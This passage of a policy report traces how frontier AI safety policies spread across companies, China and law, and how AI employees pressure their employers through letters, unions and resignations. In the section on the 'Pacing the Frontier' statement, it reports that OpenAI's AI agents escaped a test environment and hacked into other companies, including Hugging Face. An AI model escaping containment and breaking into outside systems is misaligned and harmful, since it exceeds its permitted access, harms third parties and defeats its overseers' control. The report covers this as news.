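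The deadline seems to have mattered a good deal. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their policies in the first ten days of February 2025, and the summit opened in Paris on the tenth. Unlike a drug company that missed the medical editors' deadline, a company that missed this one faced no penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that still had no framework in late 2025: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

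### What the policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine define thresholds of dangerous capability, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Cohere's policy is largely about matters such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, so it hardly belongs in the same category. Counting twelve adoptions therefore overstates how far METR's original idea had spread.

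The three laboratories that moved first are closer to one another. At the end of 2025 their rules on biological and similar weapons ran roughly as follows:

| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon and use it | The model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model could help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
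| Tests | Full testing once a model is notably more capable than the last one fully tested | Automated tests, backed by deeper studies with experts | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
| If a model crosses it | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, and a pause if the company cannot provide them | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A written safety case, which the company reviews before general release |

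The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, because companies measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are stricter than a comparison with rivals' latest models, which would nearly always let a company conclude that its new model added little danger. But the thresholds also use words like "significantly" and "sufficiently", which leave the final judgement to the company.

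### How the norm reached China

The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. In both texts, companies promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to disclose what the models can and cannot do, and to study the risks of the most advanced systems.

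AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul text. The companies undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but none promises to withhold a model that exceeds one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to reassure its technology companies after an earlier crackdown. The Chinese text adds duties on data security and on open-source models, an area where Chinese developers are especially strong.

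An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was behind these commitments, along with a think tank that belongs to the ministry. According to Singer, the alliance's earlier pledges had laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies had good reason to sign. A direct invitation from abroad had persuaded one Chinese developer, and within seven months the state-linked alliance had persuaded sixteen more. Singer adds that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort, because ideas with Chinese roots last longer in its politics.

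Professional contacts are easier to see in the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese and foreign experts. In 2025 they published a risk management framework with two kinds of threshold. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that controls should be tightened, and crossing a red line means that development or release should be suspended. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to models in seven areas of risk, and Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the work under the same title in February 2026. The framework is the nearest Chinese equivalent of METR's proposal. However, a research institute that tests models can recommend a suspension much more easily than a company can carry one out. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had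 no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026.

Chinese developers tend to look to their government for guidance instead. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that they generally treat safety as a compliance matter, while regulators remain focused on information security and political content. Official guidance has gradually broadened. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's national AI safety framework covered catastrophic risks and open-source models more extensively than the first. A third version followed in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

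The best evidence of changed practice in China comes from a company with no published policy. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further, requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is short, and nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them, but Z.ai did delay a release because of the danger. Its promise at Seoul, the example of American rivals and the wish to avoid trouble with its own government could each have contributed, and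 there is no good way to separate their effects.

Similar vocabulary can also hide different aims. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear unusually often near "safety" in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. The most closely associated word was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States, and "stability" in China. Some of the difference arises because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. They studied government documents, so the finding does not show that engineers in the three places misunderstand one another, but it is a reason to be careful about counting a Chinese pledge on *anquan* as a pledge to test AI models for biological weapons risks.

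### Companies' own rules become law

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 that September. Both draw on the companies' frontier safety policies, as METR had hoped in 2023.

Under the code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. California law now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds. The company chooses the thresholds itself, so it can lower its risk of being caught breaking its commitments by making fewer of them. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties,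 which leaves it freer to revise its voluntary policy.

These laws have probably done more than rivalry to keep the policies up to date. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But its reviewers said some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. They also ranked Mistral last of nine companies, so being based in Europe has evidently not been enough to make a developer adopt the norm.

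### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt the norm, gave up the norm's most demanding part. Earlier versions of its policy said that the safety levels "implicitly" required it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 contained no such commitment. It separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of its rivals from those Anthropic thought the whole industry should take, and moved the most expensive ones, such as security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves, into the second group.

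Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved vague in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

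The old promise had always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. METR had suggested such an exception from the start, so companies were copying it along with the rule.

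Critics were angry partly because they had believed the promise was firm. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. One reader who replied to the post on the forum LessWrong reported hearing that from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times. Professional networks sustain norms partly through such informal assurances, which here seem to have led outsiders to trust a commitment that the written text had already qualified. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was giving up on hard commitments altogether, though he gave it credit for saying so openly.

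Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, came to view Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise it would not keep. They also noted that it had not lowered any existing safeguard. It had promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company, and to match a rival's better safeguards where the cost was similar. Their main worry about other companies was that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open. By July the Future of Life Institute judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's exception predated Anthropic's retreat, so imitation cannot fully explain these changes. All four companies faced the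 same competition, and none could secure its rivals' good conduct alone.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the problem lies in how companies design these policies. Each policy governs one company's decisions, and none sets out what the others would do if a dangerous model escaped or a safeguard failed. In an emergency, rival laboratories, cloud providers and officials might have to discuss their responses for the first time. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When they do not know the threshold for disaster, they stop cooperating, even though all of them would prefer to avoid it. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests looks very similar to this uncertainty about the threshold.

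Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a register in which companies and other organisations record what they would do in specified scenarios. A company that filed a good plan might qualify for government contracts, and one that failed to act on its plan might forfeit a bond. Professional networks could help write the scenarios but could not offer the contracts or hold the bonds.

### Who carried the norm, and how far

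The network deserves most of the credit for the policies' content. A few people worked out the idea, Anthropic adopted it before any law required it to, and OpenAI followed within three months. The start-up Magic published a policy in July 2024, half a year before it signed the Seoul commitments. Apart from Google DeepMind, whose timing is ambiguous, the other eight companies with policies signed at Seoul or afterwards, and most published close to a deadline that governments had set. China's larger group of signatories joined through a body tied to a ministry. So the network could supply a text and persuade a few closely connected laboratories to adopt it, but governments were responsible for most of the spread beyond those laboratories. Governments might have had little to ask for, though, if METR and Anthropic had not written the text first.

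Experts continue to spread the idea between countries. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. Zeng Yi of Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge helped lead the report, and contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. Two other contributors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had helped write *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of the twelve published policies. The recommendations do not bind the companies whose employees took part.

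Countries have got to different points:

| | In words | In policy | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers signed at Seoul | Nine companies have published policies, counting Google DeepMind with its parent; California requires large developers to have one | Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025, but four leading developers have since weakened their promises to pause |
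| European Union | Mistral signed at Seoul | The code of practice calls for a framework, but Mistral had published none by July 2026 | Little public evidence |
| China | Three companies signed the Seoul commitments and seventeen the domestic ones | A state-backed laboratory has a framework, but the leading companies had published none by July 2026 | Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks |
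| South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates | Five companies signed at Seoul | Naver, Cohere and G42 have published policies | Little public evidence |

The clearest case of a company doing what its safety policy required came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It turned on filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it tightened security against theft. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic could bear the burden of these measures without waiting for its rivals. A long pause in development would have been a far greater burden, and no company has yet paused for long because its own policy required it.

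## How AI employees press their companies, and how far the pressure travels

A company that ignores its own safety policy may still have to listen to the people who build its models. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply and each of them therefore had considerable power. Belfield begins with this remark and asks where that power comes from and whether it will last.

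### What staff can cost a company

Staff bargaining power depends on how much they can harm their employer by holding out, compared with how much they would lose themselves. A team whose absence would delay a model by three months can do a lot of harm, and its members lose very little if they have savings and other job offers. Belfield took five factors that affect this balance from the labour economists Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, and found that most favoured AI staff in 2020. Several of these factors have changed since.

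| Factor | Belfield's view in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | AI services need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity | The upkeep continues, but Google now also has a classified contract with the Pentagon, a customer less sensitive to protest |
| The structure of bargaining | It favours employers, because few staff belong to unions and many have signed confidentiality agreements | Only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs are in unions, according to Steinhorn, though a new British law has made recruiting easier |
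| How the company produces | It depends on highly skilled people and could not carry on with a skeleton crew | At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and leads a growing share of the research |
| The job market | Demand for specialists exceeds supply, although estimates of their number ran from 22,400 to 300,000 | Leading researchers are still scarce, while thousands of other technology workers fear layoffs |
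| Willingness to act together | Fairly high. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5 per cent of all tech workers | More than 1,300 employees signed a single statement in the summer of 2026 |

Automation most threatens staff leverage. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its own software (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September it published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A company that can keep going for a month without half its engineers has much less reason to give in to them. The few people who decide what the systems work on and check the results may become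 harder to replace, but many of them will be managers.

Organisers at Google DeepMind told Steinhorn they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. They think they are in a strong position for the moment. They say the company worries so much about losing people that it has made no layoffs in years.

### Why nobody wants to sign first

Staff with plenty of bargaining power still have to use it together, and most would rather not go first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this difficulty using an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose the crowd works for an AI company where a protest letter is circulating, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, which leads the person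 with a threshold of 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the next person, and the process continues until all 100 have signed.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the letter stops at one signature, because everybody else is waiting for at least two names. Ninety-nine of the hundred people have the same views as before, yet an outsider would think the first company was in revolt and the second had one malcontent. A small protest is therefore poor evidence that staff are content. A company can also halt a movement by dismissing or promoting a single employee, if it happens to pick the right one.

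In the second company everybody would sign if they knew that everybody else would, because even the most cautious person is willing to join 99 others. An organiser who collects names privately, and publishes the letter only when there are enough, can get 100 signatures where an open list would get one. People have to trust the count, so the organiser must verify that signers work where they claim to. Hiding names from the employer also helps, because it makes signing less risky. In November 2025, more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees warned in an open letter that the company's AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

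Real thresholds depend on who has signed as well as how many. One famous researcher may reassure colleagues more than fifty strangers do.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. In Belfield's explanation, the work could go ahead only if government, management and staff all accepted it. The government and the managers seem to have believed that only they had to agree.

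The staff had established a norm in Google's policy and, for some years, in its practice, but only at that one company. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. The victory also did not settle the next dispute inside Google. By August employees were writing another letter, this time against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The biggest protest of that year did cross borders. In November 20,000 employees and contractors in offices around the world stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end forced private arbitration for full-time staff, a gain for the protesters themselves of the kind that unions have always been better at winning.

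Alphabet, Google's parent company, removed the weapons pledge from its guidelines in February 2025. The staff had no contractual say in the decision.

A year later, employees tried to defend a similar limit at two companies at once. The Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for mass surveillance of Americans and for killing without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* gave an early count of more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers weren't publicly named, but all were verified as current employees. The organisers understood the threshold problem. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes,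 they accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

Nearly a thousand people eventually signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, which also reported that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon in April. A spokeswoman said the company remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google had thus accepted the two limits in words, but Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October, did not believe the company's military contracts required enough human oversight to honour them.

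The letter spread from one rival company to another, which the Maven letter had not done, but it achieved less. Two plausible reasons for its failure are that fewer Google employees signed than in 2018, and that the government had since shown it would punish a company for refusing, by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The published counts of signers are by company rather than by country, so it is unclear how many worked outside the United States.

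### Appeals to officials

Some employees have looked for help outside the company. In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, asked AI companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who spoke out about safety, and to support an anonymous channel for warning regulators and the public, as the New York Post (2024) reported. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell backed them. In April 2025 more than thirty people, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company threatened its nonprofit mission, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The attorney general had the power to stop the plan. The next month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Many other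 people had also objected to the plan, so the letter was at most a small part of the reason.

The largest appeal of this kind, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

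The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the first day's list, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About 24 per cent (267) were anonymous, compared with roughly half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided". Employees must have felt safer giving their names because company leaders had already signed. Those leaders included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI then issued a statement of support, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces.

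With so many managers on the list, it is doubtful whether this counts as employees pressing their companies. Staff and managers were lobbying a third party together, and they had good reason to, because a company that stops alone risks losing ground to rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem, and Anthropic cited the same fear when it dropped its promise to pause. If Anthropic's staff had forced it to stop, OpenAI could still have continued. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A published letter does the same for Granovetter's crowd, although the hesitant members here are companies.

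Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The signers could have asked their own employers to do this but did not. They also did not ask OpenAI to apply its existing policy, although several outside experts thought that the July break-in might have reached the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had promised to pause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, a step that no employee letter had requested.

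The statement spread across companies, but only to a small extent across borders. Many of Google's AI researchers work in London, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions signers from Inherent Laboratories, a London company. But four American companies supplied all but 18 of the first day's 1,134 signatures, so hardly any can have come from China. The signers wanted an international effort but addressed their statement to one government. One Anthropic employee said that, as a foreign national, he saw American support for the effort as "existential".

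### The union drive in London

Part of a union's appeal is that, unlike a letter, it gives staff a lasting organisation. Staff at DeepMind's London headquarters began to organise after Alphabet dropped the weapons pledge. In May 2026, shortly after Google announced its classified contract, they asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as their joint representatives. Several meetings followed. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that managers had passed the matter to the personnel department, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A company spokesman replied that Google DeepMind had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith from the start.

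Bot Mutiny gives both accounts and describes the unions' next step, a November application to the Central Arbitration Committee. If the unions can show enough support, the committee will order a ballot whose result will legally bind the company. Between 1,000 and 1,200 people would be covered, depending on the report. The organisers need a majority of the votes cast, and Steinhorn says they hope over half the office will take part. The ballot had not yet taken place as of 1 December.

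The organisers intend to demand that Google withdraw from its agreements with the American and Israeli militaries and give staff the right to refuse particular projects. Management argues that the law lets staff negotiate only over hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports this. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over anything else only if it agrees to. The law also protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the allocation of duties. A dispute over the right to decline a project might well qualify, but one over cancelling a contract with a foreign army probably would not. Even a clear victory in the ballot would therefore give the staff an organisation and regular meetings with management, but would not compel Google to discuss whom it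 sells to.

The drive is limited to one company in one country, but the London staff behind it are trying to change what their Californian parent company sells to Washington and Israel. Google could respond by granting a right of refusal in London and moving the work to California. The organisers hope that British employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their method. One organiser told Steinhorn that Americans in the field worry more about human extinction than about military contracts, and that people at Anthropic put unusual trust in their founder, although some have begun to consider organising over how the company might concentrate power. The Londoners were themselves inspired by a Serbian student movement that had no visible leader, which makes a movement hard to stop by removing one person.

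*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), citing earlier research, reports that cross-border organising in technology has mostly been informal. Its examples include the 2018 Google walkout and American support for 996.ICU, a protest by Chinese programmers against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The Chinese case is encouraging because it linked engineers in rival countries, but it concerned working hours rather than AI safety.

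### Why staff stay quiet

American employees who wanted to copy the Londoners would have a harder time. Sum and colleagues explain that some other countries have industry-wide bargaining, whereas American unions usually have to win recognition one company at a time, by a majority vote in a federally supervised election. So a union at Google could not bind OpenAI. The Alphabet Workers Union, which DeepMind's American staff can join, represents only a minority of the workforce and cannot negotiate a collective contract.

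A recognised union would still have trouble making a company bargain over AI safety. American law requires an employer to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, and a court would quite likely treat a model's release date the same way. The union could still raise the subject, but the company could refuse to discuss it, and the union would break the law if it insisted to the point of deadlock. Staff could improve their chances by asking for something closer to a working condition, such as protection for employees who report hazards.

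Strikes are also risky. Since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, American employers have been able to permanently replace workers who strike over pay and conditions, although the strikers have a claim to later vacancies. This is not much of a threat to someone the company spent a year trying to recruit. It matters more to ordinary engineers, and it will matter more to everyone if software can take over their tasks.

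Many engineers also risk their visa or their shares, as well as their salary. Foreigners make up a significant part of the American technology workforce, and many hold H-1B visas, which tie them to their employer. A dismissed visa holder generally has up to sixty days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Companies usually pay part of an engineer's wages in shares that the employee comes to own over several years, typically four, so the people a company most wants to keep often have the most to lose by leaving. Someone with a $2 million grant who resigns after the first year could forfeit $1.5 million.

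Even advocates of openness generally accept confidentiality agreements, which protect trade secrets. Non-disparagement clauses are different because they forbid criticism. In May 2024, it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the terms within days. When Liguori resigned, she revealed that DeepMind's contracts also contained a lifelong clause. She had found nothing so restrictive at any other leading laboratory. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of colleagues joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that one said the point was "to basically intimidate people", even if Google could not enforce it.

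Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). British law also voids any term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety through the proper channels. But an engineer who thinks a model is coming out too early may have no crime or definite danger to report, and would have to consult a lawyer to find out. By early November Google had removed the post-employment restriction for new recruits but left existing contracts alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By December, Steinhorn writes, it was considering amending those too. One resignation and a few weeks of bad publicity had changed a written rule. Nearly a thousand signatures had achieved less on military contracts,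 though the rule was far easier for Google to concede.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in how they handled research information, and that this went beyond sharing it with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, OpenAI praised their contributions to safety and denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns. When reporters asked which policies the researchers had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly.

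The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said she had been told her offence was opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the company within minutes. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

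No independent body has reported on who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish. But all three researchers had posted in September either in favour of pacing AI development or about safety concerns, and two of them were doing work that spreads safety norms between companies or lets outsiders check that a company is keeping them. Whatever OpenAI's motives, staff who cannot tell which conversations with outsiders might get them dismissed have good reason to have fewer of them. In their letter, the three researchers said that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak and work as they used to.

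OpenAI agreed with the researchers' requests for outside safety auditors working inside the company, models that people can still monitor, and open discussion with the wider safety field. It has not said how staff can safely take part in that discussion. Union contracts commonly require an employer to show just cause for a dismissal and let an arbitrator decide whether it has done so, which would have helped whichever side is telling the truth here.

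### Threatening to resign together

A single resignation mainly attracts attention. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September 2026, saying that AI could cause human extinction, important members of the remaining staff publicly endorsed the view that companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest over the following days, which company leaders increased by calling for a slowdown. Anthropic, meanwhile, had lost one researcher out of a large staff and presumably had plenty of applicants.

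A joint resignation pledge would be an attempt to turn such gestures into bargaining power. Employees at several companies would promise to leave if a company took a specified step, such as training a more powerful model after failing its own safety tests. The promise would bind them only once enough others had made it. This would solve the problem in Granovetter's model of crowds, where one missing person can stop the rest from acting. Because the pledge would cover rival companies, employees who kept it would not need to fear that the work would move to a rival. No group of AI employees appears to have announced such a pledge so far.

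Employees at one AI company, however, did threaten to resign en masse, and it worked. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back in charge within the week. Their departure would have left the company almost empty, and they risked very little themselves because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. They also had a financial reason to act, since OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' stock at a valuation of about $86 billion.

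A pledge about safety would have neither of these advantages. Nobody is likely to offer a thousand researchers equally good jobs that don't involve building powerful AI, and their shares would lose value if the pledge succeeded. A fund for those who resigned would help somewhat, though it could hardly replace the shares. The pledge would also be hard to word, because the company would deny that a vague condition had been met and could find a way around a narrow one. Signers would also have to believe that people at rival firms would resign, even though those people would lose a fortune by leaving and could be promoted into vacant posts if they stayed.

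Belfield's distinction between "voice" and "exit" shows another drawback of resignation. When employees resign over safety, the company loses the people who cared most about it and carries on without them. Threatening to resign is useful only if the company gives way before anyone leaves.

### Whether staff care more than managers

All these tactics depend on employees wanting more caution than their employers do. The events of November 2023 at OpenAI suggest otherwise, if the board was trying to restrain Altman for the sake of safety. That is uncertain, because the board never fully explained its decision and its members had several complaints. Still, to restore Altman as chief executive, the staff used the greatest collective power that any AI workforce has shown, and they made no safety practice a condition of staying.

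The figures for July 2026 are consistent with this. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) also reported that the layoff petition at Google drew more than 4,500 signatures, while 191 Google employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. The comparison is a poor measure of support for either cause, because unions had promoted the petition across the company, where most people do not build AI models. But a union at Google would have to represent all of its members, and most of them might reasonably put their jobs first.

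Whether managers or staff are more cautious seems to depend on the company and the issue. Google's managers removed the weapons pledge and signed the military contracts, and its staff objected to both. At Anthropic, managers and staff signed the same statement in large numbers, and it is hard to say which group was more worried. People who join a union may also not be typical of tech workers. Sum and colleagues cite research in which taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicted that a tech worker would engage in labour organising.

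The objection is strongest against proposals that would let the workforce vote on when to release a model. A majority with valuable shares might vote for an early release, which would make it harder for a cautious manager to refuse. The objection is much weaker against a union that protects individuals through a right to decline work, a fair hearing before dismissal, and permission to talk to outside evaluators. Those rules would help an employee who sees a danger even if most colleagues disagree. Liguori's argument for unions depends on this kind of protection. She told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers can speak, because they see what the technology is becoming before anyone else.

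## How a framework agreement carries a standard through one multinational

A union that wins recognition at a company's London office gains no say over its California office. Global union federations try to solve this problem by negotiating with the parent company, which commits to applying a single agreement wherever it operates. Unlike a scientific society or the signatories of an open letter, the parent company can give orders to its foreign subsidiaries, so a norm it accepts could in principle apply in many countries at once.

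### Who signs, and where the companies come from

The chief executive or the head of human resources usually signs for the company, and the general secretary or president of the federation signs for the workers. National unions and works councils sometimes sign too. A firm's employees elect its works council to represent them, whether or not they belong to a union. A union or works council in the company's home country often leads the talks.

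Haipeter, Helfen and Rosenbohm give the newest count in a chapter of *Industrial relations and due diligence* (2025), a collection from the training centre of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. They found 132 agreements in force at 104 multinationals at the end of 2020. In the ILO's *Decent work in global supply chains* (2015), Felix Hadwiger had reported 112 companies with agreements in June 2015. Researchers do not all count the same texts, so the apparent fall in the number of companies may mean nothing, but the fast growth of the 2000s seems to be over. Wolters Kluwer's *Social Dialogue as Economic Security*, a commentary on developments up to the middle of 2026, also reports no revival in numbers.

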